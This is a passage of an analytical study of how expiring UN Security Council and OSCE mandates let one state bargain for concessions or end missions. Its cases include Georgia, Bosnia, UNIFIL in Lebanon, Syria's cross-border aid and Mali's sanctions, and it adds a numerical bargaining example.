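UN News' *Russia vetoes extension of UN mission in Georgia* reported that Ban had ordered UNOMIG to stop work from 16 June. Abkhazia's foreign minister expected the winding-up to take three to six months. As in Macedonia, a possible successor was already in place, since the European Union had sent a monitoring mission to Georgia after the 2008 war.

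The EU mission was larger than UNOMIG, with about 200 monitors planned, and had a mandate to cover both breakaway regions. But the authorities there would not let it in, so the monitors could watch only the Georgian side of the line. According to RFE/RL, Abkhazia's foreign minister said no EU observer would enter against Abkhazia's wishes, citing the EU's refusal to recognise it. Russia praised the EU mission as a restraint on tensions, and had little to lose by doing so while the monitors stayed out of the territory where its troops were based.

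The documented loss is therefore one of access, since no international monitoring mission patrolled inside Abkhazia after June 2009. Georgia's ambassador told the Council that it would become harder to document Russian troop movements and human rights abuses there. He also accused Russia of wanting no witnesses, but he was inferring that motive. Russia had offered another month, and Churkin said that it wanted a new mission with objective monitoring. Some Abkhaz officials also wanted the UN to stay, and had privately told Western diplomats in 2008 that they did not want to be left alone with Russian troops.

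The predictions about violence are harder to judge. Georgia's foreign ministry expected more instability and more abuses, while an unnamed Russian defence official expected no ill effects. Large-scale fighting did not resume in the following years, which counts against Georgia's prediction of instability, although the Russian bases in Abkhazia may explain the calm better than the absence of UN observers does. The closure also removed much of the evidence that would show whether abuses increased.

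### The same result without a veto

Although the OSCE has no permanent members and no Charter veto, it decides by consensus, so any one of its more than 50 participating states can block a decision. The mandate of its own mission in Georgia ran to 31 December 2008. Russia opposed an extension, and the mission had six months to withdraw.

Greece, which chaired the OSCE in 2009, tried to keep monitors in Georgia after June. Its proposal mentioned neither Georgia nor South Ossetia, but would have let monitors move freely across the ceasefire line. Russia's version reportedly required the consent of the "relevant authorities" for such movement, and Greece suspended the talks in May. Georgia's ambassador later told the Security Council that Russia had "vetoed" the OSCE mission, which was legally wrong but described the effect well.

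The OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine ended the same way. It had kept unarmed civilian monitors there since 2014, and its mandate expired on 31 March 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, because Russia would not join a consensus to extend it. The mission could do little by then, since the invasion had already forced the monitors to suspend most of their work. But after the mandate expired, the OSCE would need a new consensus, including Russia's agreement, to send such a mission back.

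These cases show that a body can have this weakness if it requires unanimity and its mandates expire, even if it gives great powers no special votes. The OSCE is in one respect more exposed than the Council, because its smallest participating state has the same power to end a mission as Russia does. Removing the expiry date would prevent a lone objector from ending a mission, but would allow a lone supporter to keep it going, a power Caron called a reverse veto.

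The EU's monitoring mission in Georgia also had an expiry date, in October 2009, and the EU's member states decide unanimously on such missions. Russia had no vote and could not block renewal, so they kept renewing it. A unanimity rule is much less dangerous to a monitoring mission when the states being monitored are not among those that must agree. The drawback in this case was that the monitors could not enter the territory Russia controlled.

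A host government can also end a mission, whatever the voting rule. On 26 February 1999, the day after China's veto on Macedonia, the Council unanimously took note that its observer mission in Angola had expired. Angola's president had written that his government saw no reason to keep the mission, according to Canada's account of its month presiding over the Council, *Letter dated 24 May 1999 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (Duval, 1999). In June 2023, Mali's foreign minister told the Council that his government wanted the UN peacekeeping force to leave without delay. On 30 June, when the mandate was due to expire, the Council voted unanimously to end it and gave the force six months to withdraw.

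Peacekeepers depend on the host government for visas, flights, supply routes and some of their security, so a majority vote in the Council to stay in Mali could not have made the mission workable. Macedonia's government, by contrast, had asked in writing for UNPREDEP to remain, so a majority vote could have kept the force in place, at least until the bombing began.

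## How a renewal deadline gives one state bargaining power

Four weeks before China vetoed the renewal of the mission in Macedonia, it told the Macedonian government that dropping its agreement with Taiwan would avoid a veto. If Macedonia had done so, the Council would probably have renewed the mandate, and the voting record would show nothing unusual. A permanent member can use an expiry date to win significant concessions without blocking a renewal, provided the other members believe that it might.

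### A worked example

Suppose a mission's mandate runs out at the end of the month. Fourteen Council members want to renew it in full, and one permanent member, the objector, does not. The penholder has two drafts, a full renewal and a trimmed one without the tasks the objector most dislikes. If neither passes, the mission closes. The numbers below are invented to show how much each side values each outcome.

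| Outcome | Majority | Objector | Objector with more to gain from lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full renewal | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| Trimmed renewal | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Lapse | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose full renewal is worth −2 to the objecting permanent member and 10 to the other 14 Council members, a trimmed renewal is worth 1 to the objector and 6 to the others, and a lapse is worth 0 to both sides. The objector would veto full renewal because it prefers a lapse, but it would let the trimmed draft pass. The others also prefer the trimmed draft to a lapse, so they adopt it. The objector gets a weaker mandate without casting a veto.

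Now suppose letting the mandate lapse is worth 3 to the objector, perhaps because the mission's reports embarrass it. It would veto both drafts, since even the trimmed one is worth only 1. No deal is possible, so the mandate ends even though the majority was ready to compromise. Something like this may have happened in March 2024, when concessions failed to save the panel on North Korea.

If the mandate instead continues until the Council votes to alter it, the majority keeps its 10 and the objector is stuck with −2 when members adopt nothing. The objector can propose the trimmed text, but it needs nine votes, and the others have no reason to swap 10 for 6. Whether it values lapse at 3 or at 300, it has no renewal to veto and so can't end the mandate by itself. The leverage passes to any permanent member that wants to keep the mandate as it is, as in Caron's reverse veto.

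The majority's bargaining position also depends on what happens if the mandate lapses. If another organisation could take over the mission's work, lapse might be worth 4 to the majority instead of 0. The majority would still accept the trimmed draft, but it would refuse any text worth less than 4. A penholder can therefore improve its bargaining position by finding a successor to the mission before the talks begin.

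### What the example leaves out

Real drafts can be cut in dozens of places, so there are usually many texts that both sides would prefer to a lapse. The example doesn't show which of these texts the Council would choose. The choice depends partly on what each side believes about the other, and the objector has a reason to mislead the other side.

Suppose the penholder also has a skeleton draft, worth 2 to the majority and 4 to the objector, and there is time for only one vote. An objector that values lapse at 3 would veto the trimmed draft but accept the skeleton. One that values lapse at 0 would accept either, but it does better if the majority believes it values lapse at 3. The trimmed draft gets the majority 6 if the objector is bluffing and 0 if it isn't, while the skeleton guarantees 2. On average, the trimmed draft is better for the majority if it thinks the chance of a veto is below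 two in three. Diplomats who dread losing a mission may well offer the skeleton even when they think a veto is much less likely than that.

The parties also expect to negotiate again the next year, which affects what they will accept now. A trimmed mandate tends to become the starting text for the next negotiation, and the aid operation in Syria shrank over successive renewals. A majority might therefore reject a cut that it would accept if it were sure no more would follow. An objector might veto a text even if it slightly prefers that text to letting the mandate lapse, so that others take its next threat seriously. But vetoes have drawbacks, including angering the host government and allies with troops in the mission, and a state that keeps threatening a veto without using it will eventually lose credibility.

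Members can also trade across subjects. When lapse is worth 3 to the objector, the trimmed draft is worth 2 less to it than lapse. A favour on another subject could make up the difference if it were worth more than 2 to the objector, and the majority would gain from the deal if it lost less than 6 by granting the favour. An objector can also bargain this way over a mission it does not oppose. If it knows the others badly want the renewal, it can threaten to block it unless they make an unrelated concession.

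### The United States and the criminal court, 2002 to 2004

In 2002 the United States used the renewal of a mission it supported as leverage. The UN Mission in Bosnia and Herzegovina trained and monitored the local police, and was due to hand over to an EU police mission at the end of the year. The United States wanted its peacekeepers beyond the reach of the International Criminal Court, a new permanent court for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It was not a party to the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, which came into force on 1 July.

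The mandate was to expire on 21 June, but the Council extended it by ten days. On 30 June it voted on a draft that would have extended the police mission to the end of the year and the NATO-led force in Bosnia for 12 months. The United Nations (2002) recorded 13 votes in favour, with the United States against. Bulgaria, one of the draft's sponsors, abstained to draw attention to the split. RFE/RL reported that without another extension the 1,500-member mission would have ended automatically at midnight. The United States then agreed to a three-day rollover. On 3 July, in a three-minute meeting, the Council extended the mandate to 15 July.

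The veto and the rollover together let the United States show that it would carry out its threat while delaying most of the damage. Its ambassador, John Negroponte, said that it vetoed the draft with great reluctance and not because of anything in Bosnia. He later attributed the veto to frustration that the Council had not taken American concerns seriously. The mission included only 46 American police officers, and France suggested that withdrawing them would be simplest. France also pointed out that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia already had jurisdiction in Bosnia, with stronger powers over national courts, and had never troubled Washington.

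The demand carried weight because other mandates were also about to expire. American officials said they would go on opposing the renewal of any UN-authorised peacekeeping mission, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. At an open debate on 10 July, South Africa's ambassador listed four more missions due for renewal that month, in Western Sahara, Lebanon, Georgia and the Prevlaka peninsula on the Adriatic, according to the United Nations' *Bosnia Mission Mandate in Question* (2002). France had a fallback for Bosnia, since the EU police could take over early, but its ambassador asked who would replace the UN in Sierra Leone, East Timor or southern Lebanon. In the terms of the example, the majority could tolerate a lapse in Bosnia, but the value it placed on a lapse in several other places was close to 0.

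The dispute then narrowed to Article 16 of the Rome Statute, which lets the Council ask the court to defer an investigation or prosecution for 12 months and repeat the request. The United States proposed using it in advance for a whole class of people. Canada and New Zealand replied that the treaty's drafters had meant it for particular cases, such as a prosecution that might upset a peace negotiation. Canada added that the Council had no power to rewrite treaties.

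On 12 July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1422, asking the court not to begin or continue, for 12 months, any case against peacekeepers or officials from states outside the treaty over acts connected with operations the UN had set up or authorised. The Council also said it intended to repeat the request every July for as long as necessary. On the same day it extended the Bosnia mission to the end of the year. The United States had wanted lasting protection and got only one year, but it also got the 14 other members to vote for something most of them had spoken against that week.

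The bargain had a weakness for the United States, because the exemption also had an expiry date. In June 2003 the Council renewed it by 12 votes, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. By June 2004, photographs had appeared of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan had urged the Council not to renew the exemption again. The United States could not find the nine votes it needed and withdrew its draft on 23 June, so the exemption lapsed without a veto.

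The United States could have gone back to blocking missions until the other members gave way. It didn't, perhaps because by then it wanted the UN's help in Iraq. The episode is good evidence that one state can use a renewal deadline to win a concession on another subject, but weaker evidence that such a concession will last.

### Bosnia again, 2021

By 2021 an EU-led force had replaced the NATO one in Bosnia, and the Council had to authorise it every year. Russia made its support for the November renewal conditional on removing references to the High Representative, the international official who oversees the civilian side of Bosnia's peace agreement and can impose laws and dismiss officials. Christian Schmidt, a German politician, had taken the post in August, and Russia refused to recognise him because the Council had not endorsed his appointment. The drafters removed the references, and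 on 3 November all 15 members voted to renew the force's authorisation for a year.

The majority kept its troops and Schmidt kept his powers, which did not depend on the vote. The deletion still had some value to Russia's friends in Bosnia, because the Bosnian Serb leader Milorad Dodik also rejected Schmidt and was threatening to pull out of national institutions.

In July 2021 Russia and China proposed closing the High Representative's office within about a year. Only they voted for the draft, and the other 13 members abstained. The office did not need the Council to renew it, so Russia needed nine votes to close it and was seven short. The force did need renewal, and when its mandate came up four months later, Russia's objection was enough to change the text of the resolution.

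### The last renewal in Lebanon

The UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) has been in the south of the country since 1978. Since 2006 it has helped carry out resolution 1701, which ended a war between Israel and the Iran-backed armed group Hezbollah. In August 2025 its mandate was about to expire, and Security Council Report's *UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL)* (2025) follows the bargaining draft by draft.

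Lebanon had asked for UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in the country, to be extended for another year. The United States wanted the force shut within a year, and none of the other 14 Council members entered the talks seeking to end it. France, the penholder, circulated a first draft on 15 August 2025 that extended the mandate to 31 August 2026. The draft also mentioned an intention to work on withdrawal, but only once the Lebanese government controlled all its territory and the parties had agreed on a political arrangement. France apparently included this as a gesture to the United States, before negotiations on the text had begun.

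The United States asked for a final 12-month renewal, with the withdrawal finished within that time. France offered a review of the conditions for leaving, with the aim of starting by 31 August 2026. The United States objected on 22 August, breaking the silence procedure. The next version, which passed, replaced the conditions and the review with a fixed date.

The Council adopted the UNIFIL resolution unanimously on 28 August amid the threat of an American veto, Bottollier-Depois (2025) reported. UN Peacekeeping's *Security Council Extends UNIFIL's Mandate* (2025) gives the terms. The Council extended the mandate "for a final time" to 31 December 2026, when UNIFIL must cease operations and begin withdrawing its personnel within a year. During the withdrawal it may protect UN staff and convoys, rescue people in danger and, as far as it can, help to protect civilians and aid deliveries. The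 Council also asked the Secretary-General to present options by 1 June 2026 for monitoring the line between Israel and Lebanon after UNIFIL withdraws.

France had secured an end date four months later than the one the United States proposed and moved the withdrawal to after the end of operations. It also kept a reference to air and drone strikes on Lebanon that the United States had tried to remove. It is impossible to know whether France could have got more. The United States could have closed the force at the end of that August by voting no. Since it accepted 16 more months, it evidently preferred an orderly exit to a sudden one. Its threat may have been partly a bluff, but the other members would have had to risk the whole force to find out.

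UNIFIL's announced end has held so far, even though another war broke out between Israel and Hezbollah in March 2026 and Israeli forces now occupy much of the south. During the talks, the United States had maintained that the Lebanese army could manage without UNIFIL. ABC News' *UN peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026) reported in late November that about 11,000 people remained in a few villages inside the occupied area and depended on UNIFIL to escort the convoys connecting them with the rest of the country. The force had 7,500 peacekeepers left and no successor.

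The Council can still extend the mandate despite the words "for a final time", but it would need a new resolution, which the United States could veto. In September, *France pushes to keep UNIFIL in Lebanon as US rejects extension* (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026) described a closed debate that had reopened the question. Lebanon's prime minister, Nawaf Salam, later said that France was preparing a resolution to let UNIFIL go on clearing mines, escorting aid and monitoring violations during the withdrawal. He told Sewell and Mroue (2026), in *Lebanon's prime minister says a proposal is underway*, that American officials were "open to considering" it. The United States may again seek a concession on another issue. MTV Lebanon's *واشنطن تشترط ربط اتفاق الإطار ببديل اليونيفيل* (2026) reported that Washington wants to tie any replacement force to the June 2026 agreement between Israel and Lebanon, under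 which Israel would withdraw gradually as Hezbollah disarms. On 3 December, NEWSru.co.il's *31 декабря мандат миротворческой миссии UNIFIL истекает, и она покинет Ливан* (2026) still gave 31 December as the mandate's expiry date.

### Counting vetoes that nobody cast

The renewals of the EU force in 2021 and of UNIFIL in 2025 are recorded as unanimous votes, but both involved a hidden veto, also called a pocket veto.

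In the worked example, the objector gets its way without a veto when lapse is worth 0 to it, and casts one only when lapse is worth 3 and bargaining fails, so a count of formal vetoes can mislead. Global Policy Forum counted 199 vetoes from 1946 to 1989 and only 17 from January 1990 to March 2004, but argued that the permanent members had kept up the pressure through quiet threats. Permanent members vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, but this may mean that they have become worse at reaching deals, not that they have more power over the outcome.

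Hidden vetoes are hard to count because they leave few written records. Security Council Report explains that a written record exists only if a draft circulates as an official Council document, which usually happens only when members expect it to pass. People who were in the room may recall an open threat, but an implied one is harder to establish, and the state concerned may deny having made it. A penholder may also leave something out of the first draft because it already knows the state would object, so no threat is ever made.

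Security Council Report proposes that an impartial think tank or university document veto threats systematically, through regular contact with Council members. For each case, the researchers would ask whether a draft existed and what it contained, which permanent member made the threat, and whether it did so in a closed meeting, in a private conversation or only by implication. They would also note where accounts conflict.

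Such a record would be useful, but it would not show how much each threat mattered. Researchers would have to judge which text would have passed without the threat. Renewals are a good place to start, because researchers can compare the new mandate with the previous one. Even so, a task may have been dropped because it was finished, money ran short or an elected member objected. The account of the UNIFIL talks is unusually detailed, and even it uses phrases such as "it appears" to describe what members wanted.

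### When the objector has a point

The objector in the example may be right and the other 14 members wrong. A majority may keep supporting a mission out of habit, or because closing it would look like abandoning the country. The objector may be the only member willing to say that a mandate no longer works, and it can use the deadline to make the others listen.

UNIFIL is the strongest case for this reply. The interim force had been in place for 47 years, and Hezbollah had built up its weapons in the area the force patrolled. Dorothy Shea, the acting American ambassador, said security conditions in Lebanon had changed radically and that the United States would not support another extension, according to The Fiji Times' *UN Security Council renews Lebanon peacekeeping mission ‘for a final time’* (2025). These arguments are about the mission itself, and a reasonable government could accept them.

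There are good answers to the arguments for closing UNIFIL. Its commander, Diodato Abagnara, says that his mandate was to support the Lebanese army, not to disarm Hezbollah, and the UN's head of peacekeeping made the same point in 2025. If the mandate was too weak, the obvious remedy was to strengthen it, but the United States asked for closure. Britain voted for the final renewal but regretted that the force would leave before resolution 1701 had been fully carried out (UK government, 2025).

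The reply doesn't apply to Bosnia in 2002, because the United States had no complaint about that mission's work. When a state demands something unrelated to the mandate, bargaining doesn't improve the mandate.

The Council could also review mandates regularly without letting one state end them. If any nine members could have renewed UNIFIL in 2025, the United States would have had to persuade at least six others not to vote for renewal to close it.

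## Syria's cross-border aid, cut back at each renewal and then ended

The Security Council renewed its permission for UN aid convoys to enter Syria ten times between December 2014 and January 2023. In that time Russia, usually with China's support, negotiated the number of border crossings down from four to one, and most of the later renewals lasted six months instead of a year. In July 2023, Russia vetoed the next renewal and the mandate ended.

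### Aid without the government's consent

By mid-2014 Syria's civil war had left more than 10 million people in need of help. The Council had demanded access for aid that February in resolution 2139, but the Syrian government still refused to let convoys in from neighbouring countries, as the American Society of International Law noted. Australia's ambassador told the Council that only 1 per cent of people in hard-to-reach areas were receiving aid, according to the United Nations' *With Millions of Syrians in Need, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2165 (2014)* (2014).

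On 14 July 2014 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2165, which Australia, Jordan and Luxembourg had sponsored. Under paragraph 2 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2165 (2014)* (2014), UN agencies and their partners could use four crossings: Bab al-Salam and Bab al-Hawa from Turkey, Al Yarubiyah from Iraq, and Al-Ramtha from Jordan. They had to notify the Syrian authorities but did not need their agreement. The Jordan Times' *UN Security Council authorises cross-border aid access in Syria* (2014) reported that Syria had warned it would regard such deliveries as an attack. Russia still voted for the resolution, and its ambassador said that the text respected Syria's sovereignty and did not automatically allow anyone to use force.

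Paragraph 3 set up the UN Monitoring Mechanism to confirm that the trucks carried only humanitarian goods. Its staff watched the trucks being loaded at UN facilities in the neighbouring countries, and watched again if customs officers later opened the cargo. They needed the consent of the countries where they worked, but not Syria's.

Paragraphs 2 and 3 were to expire after 180 days. The rest of the resolution, including a request that the Secretary-General report on how the parties were complying, had no end date. Nine years later, Council members disagreed about whether that request was still in force.

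### Ten renewals

| Resolution | Adopted | Length | Crossings | Drafts vetoed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2165 | July 2014 | 180 days | 4 | 0 |
| 2191 | December 2014 | 12 months | 4 | 0 |
| 2258 | December 2015 | 12 months | 4 | 0 |
| 2332 | December 2016 | 12 months | 4 | 0 |
| 2393 | December 2017 | 12 months | 4 | 0 |
| 2449 | December 2018 | 12 months | 4 | 0 |
| 2504 | January 2020 | 6 months | 2 | 1 |
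| 2533 | July 2020 | 12 months | 1 | 2 |
| 2585 | July 2021 | 6 months, then 6 more without a vote | 1 | 0 |
| 2642 | July 2022 | 6 months | 1 | 1 |
| 2672 | January 2023 | 6 months | 1 | 0 |

Security Council Report's *Six Days, Five Resolutions, One Border Crossing* (2020) traces the loss of consensus to December 2017, when China, Russia and Bolivia abstained on the renewal. China and Russia saw the cross-border mechanism as a temporary exception to Syria's sovereignty and wanted to replace it with "cross-line" aid, which starts from government-held territory and crosses the front inside the country. In December 2019 the Council failed to renew the mandate, and the resolution it adopted three weeks later dropped the crossings from Jordan and Iraq. The United Kingdom and the United States thought the cuts went too far but abstained, which let the resolution pass.

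For the next renewal, the penholders, Belgium and Germany, proposed in June 2020 to keep both Turkish crossings for a year and reopen the Iraqi one for six months, partly because of the risk that COVID-19 posed to north-eastern Syria. Russia's opening position was one crossing for six months. The penholders gave up the Iraqi crossing before the first vote. China and Russia then vetoed a draft with two crossings for 12 months and, on 10 July, another with two crossings for six months. That evening seven members voted against a Russian draft with one crossing for 12 months, and it failed. The next day the Council adopted a penholders' draft with one crossing for 12 months. The majority had kept out the report on the effects of sanctions that Russia requested, but Russia had got the number of crossings it wanted from the start.

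The Council never restored a crossing it had dropped, and in July 2022 it also began requiring a new vote to continue the operation after six months. Resolution 2585, a compromise between Russia and the United States, lasted six months at first, and the second six months began in January 2022 without a new vote, according to an AFP report in the Borneo Bulletin. The July 2022 text also covered six months, but Security Council Report's *Syria* (2022) noted that a further six would require a separate resolution. The operation would therefore lapse in January 2023 if the Council did nothing, which gave Russia an extra opportunity to veto it in the middle of winter.

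### July 2023

On 6 February 2023, earthquakes struck southern Turkey and northern Syria. A week later Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, opened two more crossings from Turkey, Bab al-Salam and Al Ra'ee, for three months, and later extended the period to 13 August. The UN now had the Council's permission to use Bab al-Hawa, which carried about 85 per cent of its aid to the rebel-held north-west, and the Syrian government's permission to use the other two crossings.

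The Council's permission was due to expire on 10 July. On 29 June the penholders, Brazil and Switzerland, circulated a draft to renew it for 12 months. Members negotiated on 30 June and 3 July, though Russia apparently stayed away from the second round, according to Security Council Report's *Syria* (2023). The United Kingdom and the United States wanted the Council to authorise all three crossings, but China and Russia saw no need, since Syria had already opened two of them. On 5 July the heads of seven UN agencies called for a renewal of at least 12 months, because shorter renewals raised their costs.

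On 6 July the penholders, the Council members drafting the resolution, circulated a 12-month renewal that would be considered agreed unless a member objected. Russia objected the next day and proposed a six-month renewal, with a special report on how sanctions affected aid and stronger wording on cross-line deliveries. Both drafts were finalised for a vote that day, but the Council postponed it. The penholders kept talking to Council members and to Syria over the weekend of 8 and 9 July.

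*The Demise of the Syria Cross-Border Aid Mechanism* (Landgren, Redhal and colleagues, 2023) describes the mandate's last day, Monday 10 July. That morning, the United Arab Emirates asked for another delay. The ten elected members met and backed a nine-month renewal, which the Emirates and the three African members had proposed. Later that day, the Emirates passed on changes that Russia and Syria wanted. These would have renewed the mandate for six months and made the remaining three depend on the Syrian government's written consent. The penholders expected most members to reject the changes, so they put forward a nine-month text without them. The mandate expired that night.

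On 11 July Russia vetoed the nine-month draft, which 13 members had supported, with China abstaining. Russia's own draft then failed, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. Between the two votes, Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, told members that if they rejected his draft, Russia would "not accept a technical rollover for any time period". He repeated the warning after they rejected it, according to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9371st meeting* (2023).

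Russia's veto ended the mandate, but its opponents had a last chance to save a shorter one by letting Russia's six-month draft pass. It would have passed if seven elected members had voted for it and the three Western permanent members had abstained, as Britain and the United States had done in January 2020. France and the United States objected that six months would run out in midwinter. That was a real problem for aid agencies, but the July 2022 renewal had also expired in January, and the Council had extended it in time. The length may not have been the main obstacle. Nebenzia said the dispute was about the draft's content, and China's ambassador singled out sanctions as the point of disagreement.

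Russia also had a fair complaint about cross-line aid. Syria's ambassador said no cross-line convoy had got through in the previous six months, and Russia and China blamed the armed groups that controlled the north-west. The UN agencies also wanted more cross-line deliveries, but said these could not match the scale of aid from Turkey. Closing the main aid route harmed civilians living under the armed groups' control, even if those groups were at fault for the lack of cross-line convoys.

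### Why no deal followed

This was Russia's fifth veto on the subject since 2019. After each of the first four, members had resumed negotiations and agreed on a text. Landgren and colleagues write that the earlier vetoes seemed to be part of the bargaining. Missing the deadline had not ended the mandate for good either, since the Council had renewed it a day late in 2020 and two days late in 2022.

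Russia had taken a similar tone in 2022. After its veto that July, a Russian diplomat told reporters that Russia would "obviously" veto any draft but its own (Russian Mission to the UN, 2022). The Council renewed the mandate four days later, so anyone who remembered that could reasonably have taken Russia's 2023 warning for a bluff.

Russia's threat was not a bluff, most likely because Syria now had a substitute to offer. In earlier years, a lapse would have stopped the UN's convoys and left Russia to take the blame. Keeping Bab al-Hawa open also seemed to suit Russia and Syria, because every renewal gave them a chance to complain about sanctions and ask for reconstruction money. The crossings that Assad opened after the earthquakes showed that UN aid could continue with his government's permission. These crossings came up in talks with Council members and UN officials before the vote as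 a model for a possible replacement for the mandate. In terms of the bargaining example, Russia now preferred a lapse to a trimmed renewal.

Russia's relations with the West were also very bad because of the war in Ukraine and the moves by Finland and Sweden to join NATO. That hostility alone doesn't explain the change, since Russia had already invaded Ukraine when it agreed to the renewals of July 2022 and January 2023. It is also uncertain whether Russia had decided in advance to end the mandate, because it was still sending proposals through the Emirates on the last day.

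The penholders kept looking for a compromise, but on 13 July Syria itself gave the UN permission to use Bab al-Hawa. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, wrote the same day that the Council no longer needed to adopt anything and that the mechanism was "officially dead".

### Permission from Damascus

Syria gave permission for six months, with conditions. The UN was to work "in full cooperation and coordination" with the government and have no contact with groups that Syria called terrorist, or with the administrations they ran. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent were to supervise and help with the distribution of aid.

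The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, replied on 14 July that the permission could be a lawful basis for deliveries but two of its conditions were unacceptable. OCHA said aid workers had to talk to whoever controlled the area to work there safely. It also said supervision by the two Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations would compromise the UN's independence, and was impractical because neither was present in the north-west.

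Bab al-Hawa stayed closed to UN convoys. On 10 July, 99 trucks had crossed from Turkey, 79 of them at Bab al-Hawa. By late July only 21 more had crossed, all through Bab al-Salam, according to Security Council Report's *Syria*. The UN did not expect an immediate shortage because it had moved supplies into the area before the deadline, Lederer (2023) reported in *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey*.

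On 5 and 6 August, the UN's humanitarian chief, Martin Griffiths, and Syria's ambassador, Bassam Sabbagh, exchanged letters that settled the terms. The UN could use Bab al-Hawa and would cooperate with the government in line with the UN's own principles. Griffiths wrote that the role of the two organisations "may be explored when circumstances permit". The UN had partly succeeded in resisting the conditions, and Syria had gained recognition that it could grant or withhold access.

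Syria's permission also had an end date. In January 2024 the government extended it to 13 July, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Extends Humanitarian Aid Delivery Via Bab al-Hawa Crossing* reported. Deliveries still depended on renewal every few months, but the government that many recipients had fled now decided whether to renew.

### Whether the UN needed permission at all

Lawyers and governments disagree about whether the UN had to stop its convoys when the mandate expired. On one view, a relief operation needs the consent of the state whose territory it enters, even if that state has lost control of the area, and only a binding Council decision can replace that consent. Resolution 2165 fits this view because it cites the Charter's rule that members must carry out Council decisions and replaces Syria's consent with a duty to notify its government.

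China has long argued that aid must respect the will of the government concerned. Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia, told the Council in July 2023 that the mechanism obviously violated Syria's sovereignty but had been "permissible five to seven years ago". That concession weakens the legal objection, because if the Council could lawfully override Syria's refusal in 2014, it could do so again in 2023, so the disagreement was about whether it should.

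The opposing view is that a government may not refuse consent arbitrarily. The preamble to resolution 2165 records the Secretary-General's opinion that Syria would violate international humanitarian law, the law governing armed conflict, if it arbitrarily kept the relevant crossings closed. Some aid organisations infer that the UN could have crossed the border without permission from Syria or the Council. The Syrian Forum, a non-governmental organisation, questioned the 2014 assumption that the government's consent was needed.

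Even if a refusal is unlawful, it doesn't necessarily follow that others may act as if the government had agreed. Someone must also decide that the refusal is arbitrary, and without a resolution the Secretary-General would have had to make that judgement about a member state on his own authority. Syria's offer of 13 July made the judgement harder because the government was no longer simply refusing, although its conditions were arguably arbitrary too.

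A permanent member can end an activity by blocking its mandate only if the activity needs one. If the UN could lawfully deliver aid without either a Council mandate or Syria's consent, Russia's veto took away the Council's backing but not the UN's right to send trucks. In practice, the UN acted as though it needed one or the other. It stopped deliveries through Bab al-Hawa and kept using the two crossings for which it had Syria's consent.

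### Monitors, reports and trucks

The mandate of the UN Monitoring Mechanism at Bab al-Hawa expired along with the permission for aid. The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, said checks at the crossing had been "gold standard" under the mandate, and donor governments worried that armed groups or others might now divert their aid. In his August letter, Griffiths proposed continuing a version of the mechanism. Sabbagh only took note of the UN's wish.

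UN News (2026) reported that UN teams kept inspecting cargo until the operation closed. The practical loss was therefore smaller than donors had feared, but the inspectors now worked under an exchange of letters rather than a Council mandate.

Russia also argued that the lapse had cancelled everything else in the Syrian aid resolutions, including the Secretary-General's duty to report to the Council. Other members replied that only the border crossings and the monitors had an end date, and the text of resolution 2165 supports their reading. Russia's argument is somewhat persuasive for the later requests for details of cross-border deliveries, which make little sense without a cross-border mandate, but not for the general duty to report on access to besieged areas. UN officials kept briefing the Council anyway, and OCHA was still doing so in December 2025.

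OCHA's *Syrian Arab Republic*, a factsheet on the whole operation, gives truck counts from before and after the veto. Under the Council's mandate, 58,955 trucks crossed in nine years, or about 550 a month. After July 2023, another 6,124 crossed with the consent of the Syrian authorities, but only 807 of those crossed in 2024, fewer than 70 a month.

Money was also running out, so the veto does not explain the whole drop. Sabbagh told the Council in July 2023 that donors had provided less than 12 per cent of the funds needed that year, and that the World Food Programme was about to cut food aid to more than 2.5 million Syrians. The programme had sent about three-quarters of all the trucks. The figures do not show how many more trucks would have crossed in 2024 under a Council mandate.

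Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the UN began working with the transitional authorities on simpler aid procedures, according to UN Geneva (2025). The number of trucks rose to 3,465 in 2025, more than four times the 2024 total. As trade with Syria recovered, the agencies could bring in supplies through ordinary commercial channels, and the UN ended the cross-border operation from Turkey on 31 December 2025.

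## Mali 2023, where sanctions and their monitors ended together

Seven weeks after vetoing the renewal of the Syria aid mandate, Russia vetoed the renewal of sanctions on Mali, which also ended the panel of experts that monitored them. Mali's government had requested the sanctions, unlike Syria's, which had opposed the aid mandate from the start. Four weeks before the Mali veto, the panel had published findings about Malian soldiers and the foreign fighters working with them, presumably from the Wagner Group, a Russian private security company.

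### The sanctions Mali asked for

In 2015 Mali's government signed a peace agreement with two coalitions of armed groups, the Coordination and the Platform. Article 54 invited the Security Council to act against anyone who undermined the agreement. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Establishes a Mali Sanctions Regime* (2017), the Council threatened sanctions for two years, hoping the threat would be enough. Early in 2017 France was ready to propose a resolution, but several members wanted a formal request from Mali first. Mali sent one on 9 August, and on 5 September the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2374, which established the sanctions regime.

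The resolution created a travel ban, an asset freeze, a sanctions committee and a panel of experts, initially for 13 months. The committee could list people for breaking the ceasefire, obstructing the agreement, attacking peacekeepers or blocking aid. Mali had asked for sanctions against those who blocked the agreement, but the committee could also list anyone who violated human rights or the laws of war in Mali, including members of the government's own forces and their allies.

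The committee began with an empty list and eventually added eight people, all from northern Mali. All eight faced the travel ban, and five also faced the asset freeze. The committee added no names after 2019.

Russia voted for the resolution but doubted that sanctions would help. Its ambassador, Nebenzia, told the Council that sanctions antagonise the parties and complicate negotiations, according to the UN Security Council's *The situation in Mali* (2017). In closed consultations that August, Russia had accepted that the Council should respond to Mali's request, but warned that the government was only one party to the agreement.

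In 2022 the Council used one resolution to renew the sanctions until 31 August 2023 and the panel until 30 September 2023. The penholders planned to renew both together again in 2023.

### What the panel found

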